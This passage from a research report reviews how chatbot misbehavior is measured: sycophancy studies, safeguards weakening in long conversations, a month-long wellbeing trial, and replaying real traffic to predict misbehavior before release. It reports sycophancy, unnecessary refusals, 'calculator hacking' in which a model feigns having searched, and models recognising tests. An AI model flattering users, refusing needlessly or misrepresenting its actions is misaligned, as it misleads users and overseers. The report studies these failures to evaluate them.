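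The episode is better evidence that immediate approval is a poor measure of a model's behavior, even when it comes from real people. The A/B test had no simulated users, so making simulated users more realistic would not have helped. OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and it thinks this probably made the model more agreeable. If so, users in the A/B test were likely to approve of the behavior that training had encouraged. OpenAI has since said it is adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

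### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly recommend a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards.

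OpenAI's statement is credible evidence that the problem exists, since the company can see how its models behave in long conversations and has little reason to exaggerate their weaknesses. But the statement gives no failure rates and doesn't compare models, so it can't show whether the safest model in a short test is also the safest in a long conversation.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that models from several developers gave safe replies less often as users kept pursuing a harmful goal. The study does not separate the effect of conversation length from the effects of the user's persistence or the model's own earlier replies.

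OpenAI reported that, after an October 2025 update, its model was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder. If this figure applies to individual replies rather than whole conversations, many long conversations could still contain a failure.

OpenAI has also said it is developing tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. These tests need a simulated user who stays believable as a person in distress over many messages. The main studies of simulator realism have not tested this, so a good result would still leave doubt about how the model behaves with real people in distress.

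### Two weeks of real conversation history

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether a long history of real use makes models more agreeable. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for their everyday questions. Each student had one continuous conversation, which averaged 90 messages over about ten days.

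The researchers then asked five models for advice about ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Each question ended with something like "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person asking had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies, and its labels matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

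Each model answered with no history, with a student's real history, and with a short profile of the student that a model wrote from that history. The profile imitates the memory feature of commercial chatbots. The table shows how often replies were sycophantic with no history, followed by the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | No history | Real history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
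| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

These figures allow a rough calculation that Jain and colleagues did not make. If non-significant changes count as zero, Gemini goes from the least sycophantic of the five models with no history to the second most sycophantic with a memory profile, at about 75%. The no-history ranking has a rank correlation of only 0.1 with the memory-profile ranking. Its correlation with the ranking under real histories is 0.6, although the three least sycophantic models in that ranking are within about four points of each other. The calculation is imprecise because the estimated changes apply to a reference group of participants and there are only five models. Still, a company that chose Gemini for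 its no-history score could find it much more sycophantic after turning on a memory feature.

The researchers also tested a synthetic history of the same length, made of unrelated conversations. It raised sycophancy by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. For GPT 4.1 Mini and Gemini, this was close to the effect of real histories. Much of that effect may therefore come from having a long history, regardless of the information it contains about the user. An easily generated synthetic history could therefore reveal part of the problem.

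It would miss other parts, including the largest increases, which came from memory profiles. Such profiles need a real or convincingly simulated person to describe. They also came with an instruction to personalize the reply, which may have caused some of the increase. In a second test, the students rated how closely models' explanations of political topics matched their own views. Real histories made no significant difference on average, but the explanations matched more closely when the model had correctly inferred the student's politics, which it could not do from unrelated conversations.

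Llama produced gibberish with 38% of the real long histories and 55% of the synthetic ones. The researchers excluded these cases, so Llama's sycophancy score understates how badly long use affected it.

This study used real people's messages, but every history came from conversations with GPT 4.1 Mini. The other four models were therefore tested on conversations containing replies they hadn't written, which is the usual weakness of a fixed history. The experiment also compared only complete histories with no history, so it can't show whether sycophancy grew steadily or appeared after the first few messages.

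### A four-week trial with ChatGPT users

Some effects of a chatbot appear in people's lives but not in the conversation. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a study of 981 people who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The study randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. It measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

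On average, people became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but also socialized slightly less. The researchers point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because there was no group without a chatbot.

The comparison between voice and text is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, people in both voice groups were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who used text. The differences in loneliness were 0.03 to 0.04 on a four-point scale. The adjustment is questionable because the engaging voice led people to spend more time with the chatbot (6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text). If extra time is one of the ways a voice affects people, adjusting for it removes part of the effect.

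The voices' advantage disappeared among people who used the chatbot most. With heavy use, the neutral voice was associated with less socializing and more problematic use than text. This resembles the reversal between models A and B, since the version that looks better on average looks worse for the heaviest users. But people chose how long to talk, so those who talked longest may have differed from the others in ways that explain both this result and the study's finding that heavier users were lonelier.

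Everyone in the trial used GPT-4o, so it can't show which model is better for people over a month, or whether any benchmark would have predicted that. To find out, researchers could extend the trial's design by randomly assigning people to several models for a few weeks, measuring the same outcomes, and comparing the resulting ranking with the models' benchmark scores. They would learn more about repeated use than about very long conversations, since participants in the original trial exchanged just over 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day.

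### Replaying real traffic

A developer can also estimate how a new model will behave by giving it conversations that people had with the previous one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI did this with ChatGPT and later checked the predictions against real use:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep everything up to and including each message.
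2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of bad behavior that nobody has seen before.
4. Have an LLM judge count how often each known kind occurs, and use that rate as the prediction.
5. After the release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. When the rate of a bad behavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the 13 cases where a comparison was possible, the replays were right in 12, and OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts was right in 7.

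The predicted rates were less exact but usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the results, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Overall, the replays did about as well as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, and were closer in 11 of 20 categories. They were more useful when rates changed, coming closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

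The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute the error mainly to differences between the replay software and the real product, which they believe they can fix.

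Replayed conversations look more like real use than ordinary tests do. When asked whether a conversation was a test, GPT-5.2 answered yes for 5.1% of replays, 5.4% of real conversations, and at least 98.9% of ordinary tests. A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, so scores from replays should be more representative in this respect.

### Whether replays rank models correctly

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the procedure with about 100,000 WildChat conversations and five OpenAI models. For each kind of bad behavior, it ranked the models by their rates in the replays and in actual ChatGPT use. The average rank correlation was 0.57 over 18 categories. This is much better than chance and is unusually direct evidence of predictive validity, but many pairs of models must still have been in the wrong order. The same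 judge scored both sets of conversations, so any bias it had toward a particular model would raise the correlation.

These are mostly short conversations. About 67% had no more than two user messages, so the results say little about long use.

A second comparison is more relevant to whether rankings from short conversations hold up in longer ones. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge how models from several developers replied to 10,000 WildChat prompts. They compared the results with scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in simulated multi-turn conversations designed to bring out serious misbehavior. For the 11 models with both scores, the rank correlation was 0.97.

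This suggests that short, ordinary conversations can sometimes predict a ranking from much more demanding ones. But the models came from different generations, and if newer models are generally better behaved, almost any two safety tests will rank them similarly. The result would be more convincing if it held among models released at about the same time. The researchers also suggest that common faults, such as unnecessary refusals and invented facts, may drive both scores. They had to infer some model names in the Petri data from release dates.

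### The user was answering another model

In a replay, the recorded user was responding to the old model, so the new model may have to answer a complaint about a mistake it would not have made, or may benefit from a question it would not have asked.

Williams and colleagues measured part of this effect. They had GPT-5.4 continue conversations that people had started with GPT-5.2 and others that people had started with GPT-5.4 itself. With the same replay software, the predicted rates from the two sets differed by a factor of about 2.5 at most. The effect was therefore usually smaller than the largest errors from the software. But the two models are closely related, and people probably talk to them in similar ways. The difference could be much larger for a model from another company or one with a new feature.

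The replays also stop after one new reply. Developers could learn something about long conversations by replaying only messages from turn 50 and measuring how often the new model fails there. But the old model would have written the previous 49 replies, so the replay would miss failures that build up from the new model's own mistakes. It would also miss a model that slowly encourages a user to become more dependent or more extreme, because the recorded user's messages can't change in response.

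Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their predictions in early experiments. This is reassuring for the average rate of bad behavior, which depends mostly on common, short conversations, but it is weaker evidence about rare, long ones. Developers can observe how real users react to a model only after releasing it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to find unknown failures from these reactions, so its method cannot be applied to an unreleased model.
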